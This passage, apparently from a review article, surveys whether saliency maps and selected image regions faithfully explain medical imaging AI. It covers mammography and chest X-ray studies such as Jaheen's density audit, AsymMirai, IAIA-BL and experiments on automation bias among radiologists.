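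Settings unrelated to the map can also change the score. To make a box, Qiu kept the part of the map above 50% of its range. Raising this threshold to 70% increased the success rate of class activation mapping from 52.7% to 58.8% when an IoU of 0.1 was enough, but lowered it from 14.1% to 7.1% when the IoU had to reach 0.5. The penalty on selected area similarly affects a rationale's score. Localization can be compared fairly only between selections of similar size, just as precision on the beer reviews was comparable only at similar selection rates.

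### Cancers in dense breasts

Chance levels and the mix of cases both matter in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), an audit of saliency maps for mammograms. Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue, which can hide lesions because it appears white on a mammogram, as many lesions do. If saliency maps are also less accurate in dense breasts, they help radiologists least where the images are hardest to read.

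Jaheen used 1,345 views of breasts with cancer from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of digitized film mammograms. Dense breasts appeared in 632 views and non-dense breasts in the other 713. Three types of network learned to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and each image went only to networks not trained on that patient's images. The audit tested three kinds of saliency map. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients compute importance from gradients, while occlusion blurs one small area at a time and records how much the malignancy score falls.

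A map counted as a hit if its highest point lay within 5 mm of the lesion. For a round lesion 10 mm across, this margin makes the target 20 mm across, with an area of about 3.1 cm². The median area was 159 cm² for dense breasts and 198 cm² for the others, so a random point in the breast would hit such a target slightly more often in dense breasts (about 2.0% of the time) than in the others (about 1.6%).

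**The lesion-to-background ratio.** Jaheen's other score compares how much saliency each pixel receives, on average, inside and outside the lesion. Apart from a small smoothing term, it is

score = log₂ [ (E / a) / ((1 − E) / (1 − a)) ]

where E is the lesion's share of the saliency and a is its share of the breast area. Suppose a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 13% of the saliency. Its saliency per unit of area is 0.13/0.013 = 10, and that of the background is 0.87/0.987 = 0.88. The lesion thus receives about 11 times as much per pixel, and log₂ 11.3 is 3.5 bits. A completely uniform map scores 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The smoothing term mixes in 1% of a uniform map, so that a lesion with no saliency gets a score of about −6.7 instead of minus infinity.

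Grad-CAM's highest point hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. Its average score was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, which corresponds to a lesion-to-background ratio about 45% lower. In the example above, this would reduce the ratio from 11.3 to 6.2. The table gives the differences for all three methods, where negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts. The adjusted columns compare cases that are similar in lesion type and size, breast size and several other factors.

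| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Ratio in bits | Ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Much of the gap reflects the type of lesion. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the cancers in dense breasts but only 31.8% of those in other breasts, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than masses, a ratio about 3.5 times lower. After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in the main test, and that gap came mostly from one of the three networks. When the adjustment could differ between methods, no gap was significant.

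Whether to adjust for lesion type is debatable. If dense tissue hides masses, the cancers radiologists find there will more often be calcifications, so the adjustment removes part of the effect of density. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused, Grad-CAM still had a gap of 0.51 bits. The unadjusted figures describe what happens in practice, since a radiologist reading the mammogram of a dense breast gets the map as it is, but the adjusted figures are more useful for finding the cause of the gap.

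### Does the network use the lesion?

A map that misses a lesion may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Jaheen tested this by filling the lesion and the 5 mm around it with values derived from the surrounding tissue and recording how much the malignancy score fell. The same was done with up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, and their average effect was subtracted:

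lesion reliance = drop after filling the lesion − average drop after filling other regions

If filling the lesion lowers the score by 1.0 and filling the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the reliance is 0.8. A reliance of zero means the network depends on the lesion no more than on random tissue.

Reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment, although the margin of error for the adjusted figure almost included zero. Reliance is measured in log-odds, so a difference of 0.34 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the odds of malignancy. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an average AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. Some of the saliency maps that appeared to fail therefore probably showed correctly that the network made less use of the lesion.

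The fill could explain part of this result. In a dense breast, the tissue around a lesion is often white too, so a patch filled from it may still look like a lesion, and the score would fall less. Filling other regions does not correct for this, because those regions had no lesion.

A separate control used a simple filter, with no classifier, to mark small spots brighter than their surroundings. Its maps scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, about half of Grad-CAM's unadjusted gap, so lesions in dense breasts are harder to pick out even for a method that involves no training. Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap, so the larger gap for trained networks depends on what they learned.

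The audit's relevance to screening is limited because its data included no cancers that dense tissue hid completely. Every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had found.

### From saliency maps to selected regions

Jaheen studied saliency maps for networks that process the whole image. The hit rates of 44% and 58% therefore do not predict how often GMIC or TopKSigLIP selects the right patch in a dense breast. A model that selects patches would need its own audit, which could reuse most of Jaheen's method.

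When a selection either keeps or drops each pixel, the lesion-to-background ratio is the fraction of the lesion that the model keeps divided by the fraction of the remaining breast that it keeps. If a model keeps the whole lesion and 7% of the other tissue, the ratio is 1/0.07, or about 14, for a score of 3.8 bits. If it keeps only half of the lesion and the same amount of other tissue, the score falls by one bit. Selecting more background also lowers the score, so a model cannot do well by keeping most of the breast.

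The comparison by lesion type also applies here. Patches of 256 pixels may suit a compact mass better than a line of calcifications, so a selector could seem to fail in dense breasts only because it fails on calcifications. The random regions used as a control in sufficiency tests can also provide the chance level of agreement with the outlines.

A saliency map may miss a cancer that the network used, but if a rationale misses the cancer, a correct prediction must come from other tissue or from label leakage. A rationale that includes the cancer is harder to interpret, because it also includes some of the surrounding tissue, which the predictor could be using. The lesion-reliance test would still be useful here, with the fill applied inside the selected patch.

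### Better agreement without better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps that agree better with outlines are also more faithful. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. One version had an extra loss term that encouraged Grad-CAM maps to move with the image, so flipping the image would flip the map. Neither version trained on tumour outlines.

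The table compares the two versions. Like the deletion test, IROF removes the most important parts of the image first, but it removes whole superpixels. Higher IROF scores are better.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing-game hits | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
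| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the outlines clearly improved, with the hit rate rising by nearly nine points, but there was no clear gain in faithfulness. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between data splits, so the experiment gives no good evidence that faithfulness changed in either direction.

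For tumours of the pituitary gland, both versions were right in over 94% of cases, but Grad-CAM's highest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13%. The networks may have used other parts of the image. Akter and colleagues point out that earlier research on this dataset found the tumour type could be predicted from those parts, partly because of how the dataset's creators chose the slices. If the networks did use them, a map that marked the tumour more often would look better but describe the network less accurately.

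Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) used a more direct manipulation in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They continued training a chest X-ray classifier on CheXlocalize with an additional loss for the difference between the Grad-CAM map and the radiologists' outline of the finding. They trained another version with the outlines inverted, so that its maps would highlight anywhere except the finding. The table shows the results on separate images for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest).

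| Finding | Training of the maps | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened mediastinum | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Widened mediastinum | Towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Widened mediastinum | Away from the outline | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the widened mediastinum, two networks with the same AUC of 0.87 had hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00. The networks may have learned to use different regions, which would mean that a network can be equally accurate without using the region a radiologist would outline. Or they may have used similar regions and differed only in their maps, which would mean that training can move a map almost arbitrarily. The AUC and the hit rate cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Grad-CAM may be an extreme example, because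 the same kind of training moved the maps of other explanation methods much less.

The result also affects how to judge selectors trained on radiologists' boxes, such as TopKSigLIP's. If such a selector agrees with the boxes on new images, it has learned to find lesions. This agreement is weaker evidence about which regions the classification requires, because the selector was trained to match the boxes.

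Qiu shows even more clearly that a map can match radiologists' outlines without explaining the classifier's predictions. One of its maps compares each part of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and marks whatever looks unusual. This map uses neither the classifier nor any disease labels, so it cannot explain the classifier's predictions. Yet it reached an IoU of at least 0.1 in 50.4% of cases, compared with 48.4% for class activation mapping and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying it by the classifier's own activation map raised the rate to 59.8%, the highest of all. But in a test that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the classifier, the combined map was less faithful than either class activation mapping or Grad-CAM.

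### Plausible locations and wrong predictions

Even if agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, it might help identify wrong predictions. A radiologist could distrust a model whenever its map highlighted an unexpected region. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital and applied to X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, and whether this separated correct positive predictions from false ones. Between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were false.

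For the convolutional network, concentration on the chest had an AUC of 0.484 at the original hospital, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better in both places, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.685. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive predictions in Hanoi would have cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it only to 50.3%, and at the original hospital it would have raised the share slightly. Adding the map to a warning system based on confidence never improved its AUC by more than about 0.01.

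This test used the whole chest as the plausible region, so a precise match with a lesion could still be more informative. The breast tissue slides offer some evidence of this. Hernandez and colleagues found that attention ranked tiles inside the outlined lesion above other tiles equally well whether or not the model classified the slide correctly. When they gave the model only the tiles inside an expert's outlines, it became better at separating benign from atypical slides but not at three finer distinctions, such as the one between atypical ductal hyperplasia and ductal carcinoma in situ. It still often misclassified the slides in those three comparisons.

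## Predictions whose evidence lies in no single region

Most mammograms contain no tumour for a radiologist to outline. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, a study of 401,682 women in England, 7.52% of first screens and 3.01% of later ones led to a recall for further tests. About 96% of the women therefore had a normal result, which depends on the whole of both breasts. A small region also contains only part of the evidence for a prediction that compares several images or depends on a pattern across the breast. When the prediction is of cancer years ahead, there may not yet be a lesion to select.

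### Normal results

One patch that shows a tumour can justify a prediction of cancer, but a few healthy patches, such as those REAL-X selects, reveal little about the rest of the breast.

Patches selected as a rationale for "healthy" would still pass a sufficiency test. Only 0.21% of breasts in the NYU data had malignant findings, so a predictor that had learned how rare cancer is could give "healthy" a probability of 99.8% without receiving any patches. Even an empty rationale would then seem sufficient. Masking can make this worse. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that hiding unimportant regions pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible.

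Saliency maps have a similar difficulty. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize whether an image contained a green pixel. For images without one, the prediction depended on the absence of green, but a standard saliency method marked pixels of other colours, which gave no information about the class.

They address this by computing the map for "no green pixel" on an image that does contain one, where the green pixel receives a negative score. Similarly, one could map the "healthy" score on mammograms with cancer. This could show which findings count against a normal result, but it would describe the model's general behaviour, not the evidence in a particular normal mammogram.

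The absence of an object can also influence a prediction of cancer. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin photographs in which every benign lesion had a coloured marker added, while discouraging the network from using the marker as a sign of a benign lesion. The network then recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a marker but only 17% of those with one. It had apparently learned to treat a missing marker as a sign of cancer, which a rationale showing only the lesion would have hidden. Discouraging both uses of the marker raised recognition of malignant lesions with a marker from 17% to 43%.

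### Evidence for and against each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a text method that selects separate evidence for each possible answer. For every review, the method looks for words that support a positive rating and words that support a negative one, whatever the true rating.

In the search for negative evidence, for example, the selector picks words from both negative and positive reviews, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates from those words alone whether the review was negative. The selector learns to help the discriminator when the review is negative and, when it is positive, to mislead the discriminator by picking the most negative-looking words available.

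The selector can pick only words that occur in the review. Suppose "watery" occurs in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, with equal numbers of each. If the selector picks the word wherever it occurs, then when the discriminator receives "watery", the probability that the review is negative is 20/(20 + 2) = 91%. A comma is useless as a code for "negative" because the selector can pick one just as easily from a positive review. Assuming for simplicity that words occur independently, Chang and colleagues proved that the best strategy is to choose words that are more common in the relevant class.

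On beer reviews, the method's precision was 76.2% for appearance, compared with 72.0% for the 2016 method at the same selection rate. For smell it was much worse, at 50.3% compared with 70.5%. When a review contains little evidence for one side, the method can select text about a different aspect. In one review, it chose a phrase about the beer's "frothy light brown head" as evidence of a good appearance, and "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth, as evidence against it. Similarly, the evidence it selected against a hotel's cleanliness rating often came from passages about other aspects of the hotel.

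On a normal mammogram, the search for evidence of cancer would probably select the region that looks most like a tumour, such as a benign calcification. This would be useful because a radiologist could check the strongest evidence against the normal result.

Evidence of health is much harder to find because a mammogram with cancer consists mostly of healthy tissue, so most kinds of healthy patch are about equally common in both classes. If one kind occurs in 95% of healthy mammograms and 94% of those with cancer, selecting it makes the discriminator only 50.3% sure. The proof does not constrain the choice among features that are no more common in the relevant class. In practice, the selector might select fatty tissue, which is associated with lower risk, or a mark left by a particular scanner. Neither would show that the rest of the breast was free of cancer. The training loss also penalizes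 selecting less than a preset share of the input, which discourages an empty selection.

Text has such cases too. A contract may be risky because it lacks a clause limiting liability, and no selector can highlight a missing clause. But writers often put an absence into words, which gives a selector a sentence to pick that a mammogram doesn't contain. For example, a pathology report may state that there are no tumour cells in the small vessels.

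### Comparing the two breasts

Mirai, which Yala and colleagues published in 2021, predicts a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes its design. An encoder converts each of the four standard images into features, and a second network combines them. Another part estimates clinical risk factors, and a final layer adds up the risk year by year. The training data came from 56,786 patients.

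*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Mirai depends on differences between the breasts. When mirrored images were used to make the two sides identical, Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even for examinations with lesions that needed follow-up. A lesion alone is therefore not enough for Mirai to predict high risk, because the prediction also depends on the tissue in the other breast. However, the test may exaggerate this dependence, since perfectly symmetrical breasts are unfamiliar input.

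The team then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's encoder but computes risk only from local differences between the breasts. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, write out the calculation for their own version:

D = |Z_right − Z_left|

Δ(h, w) = ‖W · M(h, w)‖

risk score = ½ · (largest Δ from above + largest Δ from the side)

Z contains the encoder's features at each position, and D is the difference between the two breasts. M(h, w) takes the largest differences near position (h, w), which allows for slight misalignment. W contains learned weights, and ‖·‖ turns the weighted differences into one number. If the largest differences in the two views are 0.8 and 0.6, the risk score is their average, 0.7.

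In each view, AsymMirai marks the area with the largest difference, called the prediction window. It covers 1/25 of the image, or about 5 × 6 cm. The score comes directly from these windows, so they are closer to a rationale than a heat map computed afterwards would be. But they are not a strict rationale, because the encoder processes the whole image and the features in a window can contain information from outside it.

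The table compares the AUCs of the two models. *SideAge-RiskNet* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the later tests, which used EMBED and 248 examinations from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

| Test | Model | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED, Donnelly and colleagues | Mirai | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| | AsymMirai | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| EMBED, Ding and colleagues | Mirai | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
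| | AsymMirai | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Cedars-Sinai, Ding and colleagues | Mirai | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | AsymMirai | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Using only local differences lowered performance by at most 0.05 in the original test and by up to 0.11 in the later tests. AsymMirai's five-year predictions at Cedars-Sinai were close to chance. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.7 in the original test, so they shared about half of their variance. Differences between the breasts therefore seem to account for much, but far from all, of what Mirai does.

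The windows did make some errors easy to recognize. In patients who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai had responded to an implant that was missing from one view, to poor positioning and to benign calcifications. Mirai gives only a score, so a user can't identify such cases from its output.

Comparisons over time raise the same difficulty. In the English data, the recall rate at later screens was less than half that at first screens. Earlier images probably help lower the rate, although first screens also reveal long-standing harmless findings that need checking only once. *STA-Risk* (2025) describes a risk model that uses differences between successive examinations and between the two breasts. If such a model showed only a region of the newest image, a radiologist would not know whether the tissue had changed. The rationale would omit the earlier image, just as a rationale made only of image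 regions omits the troponin value that determines which heart or chest image matters.

### Patterns across the breast

Radiologists grade breast density from 1 (almost entirely fatty) to 4 (extremely dense). The same dense patch could come from a breast of grade 2 or grade 4. A selector that picked the densest patches would make both breasts look alike, while evenly spaced samples would give a good estimate of the share of dense tissue. An evenly spaced mask is therefore a sensible rationale for density, even though it explains nothing about a tumour.

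To recognize calcifications along a duct, by contrast, a model has to keep particular patches and their arrangement. One patch may show only a few specks, while the suspicious line is visible only across several. GMIC could not detect such a line from its six patches, even if they covered all of it, because its second network does not receive their positions.

In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain risk through the composition of the whole breast. They divided mammograms into patches, grouped similar patches using Mirai's encoder, and calculated what proportion of each image's tissue belonged to each group. A simple statistical model then predicted five-year cancer risk from these proportions.

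The groups associated with higher risk included dense tissue and scattered microcalcifications with no suspicious cluster. Other groups consisted mostly of skin markers or the small clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. These give no information about the surrounding tissue but may indicate that a patient has had problems before.

This kind of explanation suits widespread evidence better than a single highlighted patch does. However, the statistical model predicts cancer rather than Mirai's score, and Jia and colleagues do not report its accuracy. Their results show what information Mirai's encoder captures, but not how much of it Mirai uses.

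### Forecasting cancer before there is a lesion

Some apparent forecasts are early detections of existing cancers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a cancer found within a year of a mammogram may already have existed when the mammogram was taken. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison in which Mirai's AUC over five years was 0.67. Three systems designed to detect existing cancers reached 0.63 to 0.65, and the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a conventional risk calculator, reached 0.61. Part of Mirai's five-year score may therefore come from signs of cancers that are already present.

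If no lesion exists yet, researchers can only compare the highlighted region with the place where a cancer later appears. Donnelly and colleagues examined 549 patients whose prediction windows stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 for the 183 of them with enough follow-up. The researchers had expected stable windows to mean that the model had detected abnormal tissue before a lesion developed. Instead, most of these patients had a low risk of cancer and breasts that had changed little. Only five developed cancer, and in four of them the window had been on or next to the site of the later cancer. This is encouraging, but five cases are very few, and a 5 × 6 cm window is large enough that it could overlap the site by chance.

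For patients who later develop cancer in one breast, SideAge-RiskNet predicts which breast it will be. It combines image features with an estimate of each breast's "age" based on its appearance. The AUC for predicting the affected side was 0.73 on EMBED and 0.83 at Cedars-Sinai, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 without the age estimates. A whole breast is a very coarse location, but researchers can check the prediction without an outlined region.

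Ding and colleagues also show heat maps for a patient 4.38 and 2.34 years before a diagnosis of cancer in the left breast. The later map marks that breast more strongly, and they say this closely matches the lesion's growth. Two selected examinations of one patient can't support this claim, especially without an outline of a lesion at either date.

Ghosh and colleagues used radiologists' reports to explain risk scores. They replaced Mirai's encoder with one trained on mammograms and reports, which lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.85 on their main dataset. They then split the encoder's output into 16,384 features and identified those that raised the predicted risk most. To describe a feature in words, they switched it off and found the report sentence whose match with the image weakened most.

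In their example, the sentence was "Mass in the left breast needs additional imaging", which describes a visible finding rather than an early sign of a future cancer. The method always selects some sentence from the report and cannot describe a pattern the radiologist did not notice or write down.

### What a model could show instead

When a prediction depends on a comparison, the rationale could be a pair of regions, one from each breast or one from each examination. The predictor would have to receive both, and the rationale would cover twice the area. Exclusion tests would also have to change, because blacking out a region in one breast creates a new difference between the two, which could raise the predicted risk. Replacing the region with its mirrored counterpart from the other breast would remove the difference, as in the test of Mirai.

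When the evidence is spread across the image, the predictor could receive a few patches and a stated property of the whole image, such as the density grade. A radiologist can check that grade, unlike the hundreds of unnamed whole-image features that GMIC uses. However, the predictor would lose any whole-image information that the stated property leaves out. The grade could also leak the label, so a radiologist or a separately trained model should supply it.

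For a normal result, a model could show its most suspicious region and that region's low score. In AsymMirai, no other window in the same view can score higher, so the marked window provides some information about the rest of the image, although the radiologist still has to trust the scores.

The last option is to show no region. The radiologist then has nothing to check for that mammogram and must rely on how often the model misses cancers. This still seems better than highlighting an arbitrary patch of healthy tissue, which would suggest that the patch justified the result.

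## What a highlighted region tells a radiologist

Suppose a model gives a beer a low rating for palate and selects the phrase "lack of carbonation" as its rationale. The phrase names a fault, and a reader can judge whether that fault deserves a low rating. If a model predicts cancer and selects a patch of a mammogram, the radiologist learns only where to look. The patch may contain a mass with a ragged edge, specks of calcium beside it and a faint artefact from the scanner. The prediction could depend on any of these, or on how bright the mass is.

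The phrase isn't a complete explanation either, since the predictor may have responded only to the word "lack". But a reader knows what the phrase means, because the reviewer has already put the observation into words. A radiologist has to interpret the highlighted region of a mammogram, and may see something in it that the model did not use.

A highlighted region explains some predictions better than others. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, point out that highlighting a vase helps to explain why a model identifies a vase in a picture, but not why it classifies the vase as Roman. Similarly, a highlighted mass is a fairly good explanation for a prediction that a mass is present, but a poor one for a prediction that the mass is malignant. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has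 spread, doctors found that one type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the logic behind the classification.

### The Duke system: comparing a mass with known cases

Barnett and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, built IAIA-BL to identify a feature as well as its location. Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers, compares a saliency map to a property appraiser who says only that the roof and the backyard affected the price. In Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022), Rudin says IAIA-BL is more like an appraiser who points out a copper roof and a pool, and shows how much similar features added to the price of other houses.

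The feature is the margin of a mass, the edge where it meets the surrounding tissue. A margin can be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with lines radiating outwards). Spiculated margins are a common sign of invasive cancer. IAIA-BL starts from a crop around a mass that a radiologist has already marked, so it does not search the mammogram for masses.

A network converts the crop into a grid of 14 × 14 positions with 512 numbers each. It compares every position with 11 *prototypes*, which are small pieces of training images with a known type of margin. The similarity score is

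s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where d is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a score of about 2.4, and a distance of 3 gives about 0.3. For each prototype, IAIA-BL averages the nine highest of the 196 scores. It combines the averages into one score for each type of margin: C for circumscribed, I for indistinct and S for spiculated. The radiologist can see which part of the mass resembles which earlier case.

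The prediction of malignancy uses only these three scores:

m = −16·C − 10·I + 6·S

probability of malignancy = σ((m − 155) / 100)

Raising S by 10 multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.8, while raising C by 10 divides them by about 5. A radiologist can question a formula like this. For example, a higher score for an indistinct margin lowers the predicted risk, but *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes such margins as raising it moderately. The negative weight may partly reflect how the three scores depend on each other, but nobody could have noticed it in an ordinary network.

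Three numbers could also carry a hidden code for the diagnosis, as a mask can. To guard against this, Barnett and colleagues trained the margin classifier first, without the malignancy labels, and kept it fixed while training the final step.

### What the detailed labels changed

The team first tried ProtoPNet, a general-purpose model of the same kind. It was accurate but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a loss term that penalized prototypes for responding elsewhere. On the remaining training images, the term penalized responses outside the lesion.

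The table compares the result with ProtoPNet and with an ordinary network explained by Grad-CAM. The last two rows give the share of each map's strongest 5% that lay in the right area.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Inside the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

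The detailed labels kept the model's attention on the lesion without lowering its accuracy. They were less effective at directing it to the margin, since 59% of the strongest responses still lay outside the parts the radiologist had marked.

IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole crop and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. These differences are uncertain because there were only 75 test images. The system also covers fewer than half of the masses in the original data. Barnett and colleagues left out 620 of the 1,136 images, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin. An obscured margin usually means the patient needs more imaging.

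### The right place with an unreliable reason

Moffett and colleagues tested the trained system on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells detection software. The AUC for classifying margin type fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on the iCAD images, which had labels only for whether a margin was spiculated. The comparison models' AUCs fell about as much. Yet 100% of IAIA-BL's strongest responses on the Emory images and 92% on the iCAD images lay inside the lesion's box.

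Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can carry over to new hospitals even when accuracy does not. But only the location of the highlighted region carried over. The system's prediction of margin type, with an AUC of 0.63, is too unreliable to serve as a reason. The 100% may also be partly due to the boxes, because ProtoPNet and both saliency methods also scored higher at Emory than at Duke. The Emory boxes may have filled more of each crop.

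Unlike a bare patch, even an unreliable reason gives a radiologist something to check. If the system calls a smooth mass spiculated, the radiologist can see the error. The comparison with an earlier case is harder to check because the system does not specify how the two are alike. They might share a pattern of radiating lines, or only a similar brightness. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), learns prototypes at several scales, so it can point to finer details of the margin. This narrows the region further but still does not specify how the cases are alike.

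### Report sentences tied to regions

A written report can also supply the reason that a highlighted region leaves out. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that drafts reports for X-rays, including mammograms, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. They also compute Grad-CAM maps that depend on the user's question, so a question about calcifications can produce a different map from one about a mass. The model is for research only and is not cleared for clinical use.

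*Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* links findings on mammograms to local regions of the image. Its two kinds of map scored 56% and 64% in the pointing game on VinDr-Mammo, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026).

Even if a heat map changes with the question or highlights a spot inside the box a radiologist drew, the highlighted region may not be what led the model to write its sentence. A language model might write "spiculated mass" partly because the phrase is common in reports, and a heat map computed afterwards could still mark the mass.

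A more direct test would fill one region with healthy-looking tissue and generate the report again. If the region contained the only calcifications, the sentence about them should disappear, while the sentence about breast density should stay. Filling other regions of the same size would serve as a control. The MammoSeek experiment comes closest to this test. Its reports were much less accurate when the agent could not zoom in, but this removed every enlarged view at once, so the result does not show which region a particular sentence depended on.

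Explanations in words can also mislead. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment, radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format.

### Boxes and typical cases on chest X-rays

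A randomized experiment in 2022 compared the two kinds of explanation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the important regions, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. The table shows how often the physicians reached the right diagnosis.

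| Advice | With boxes | With a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped more when the advice was correct; when it was wrong, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain was for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a typical case. For one collapsed lung, both groups were right 97% of the time. This suggests that boxes helped mainly by showing physicians where to find something they might otherwise have missed, which doesn't require understanding how the model works.

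Physicians who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice, and they followed it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. The boxes apparently saved time partly because people checked less. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. Radiologists wrote the explanations, and a real model's regions would often be less accurate.

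### Wrong advice on mammograms

Wrong advice can badly mislead radiologists even without a highlighted region. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

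A later experiment found that heat maps reduced the harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI suggestions, and finally with both suggestions and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When readers saw the suggestion before forming their own opinion, they followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions without maps and 17.8% with maps. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and maps.

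This is encouraging, but every reader saw the maps last, at least a month after the previous session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning to distrust the system. The altered suggestions were also unlike real errors. If the researchers changed only the category, the map still came from the model's original prediction, and readers could have noticed that it didn't match the suggestion. In a real error, the map comes from the mistaken prediction and may make it more convincing.

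### What happens where there is no mark

Highlighting regions also affects how radiologists read the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without software that scores suspicious regions. Their average AUC was higher with the software. They spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the software has flagged the cancer.

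Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when software fails to highlight a cancer. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 examinations without AI and, six weeks later, with commercial software that outlines suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. With the software, median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, and the readers looked at fewer points per second on these images.

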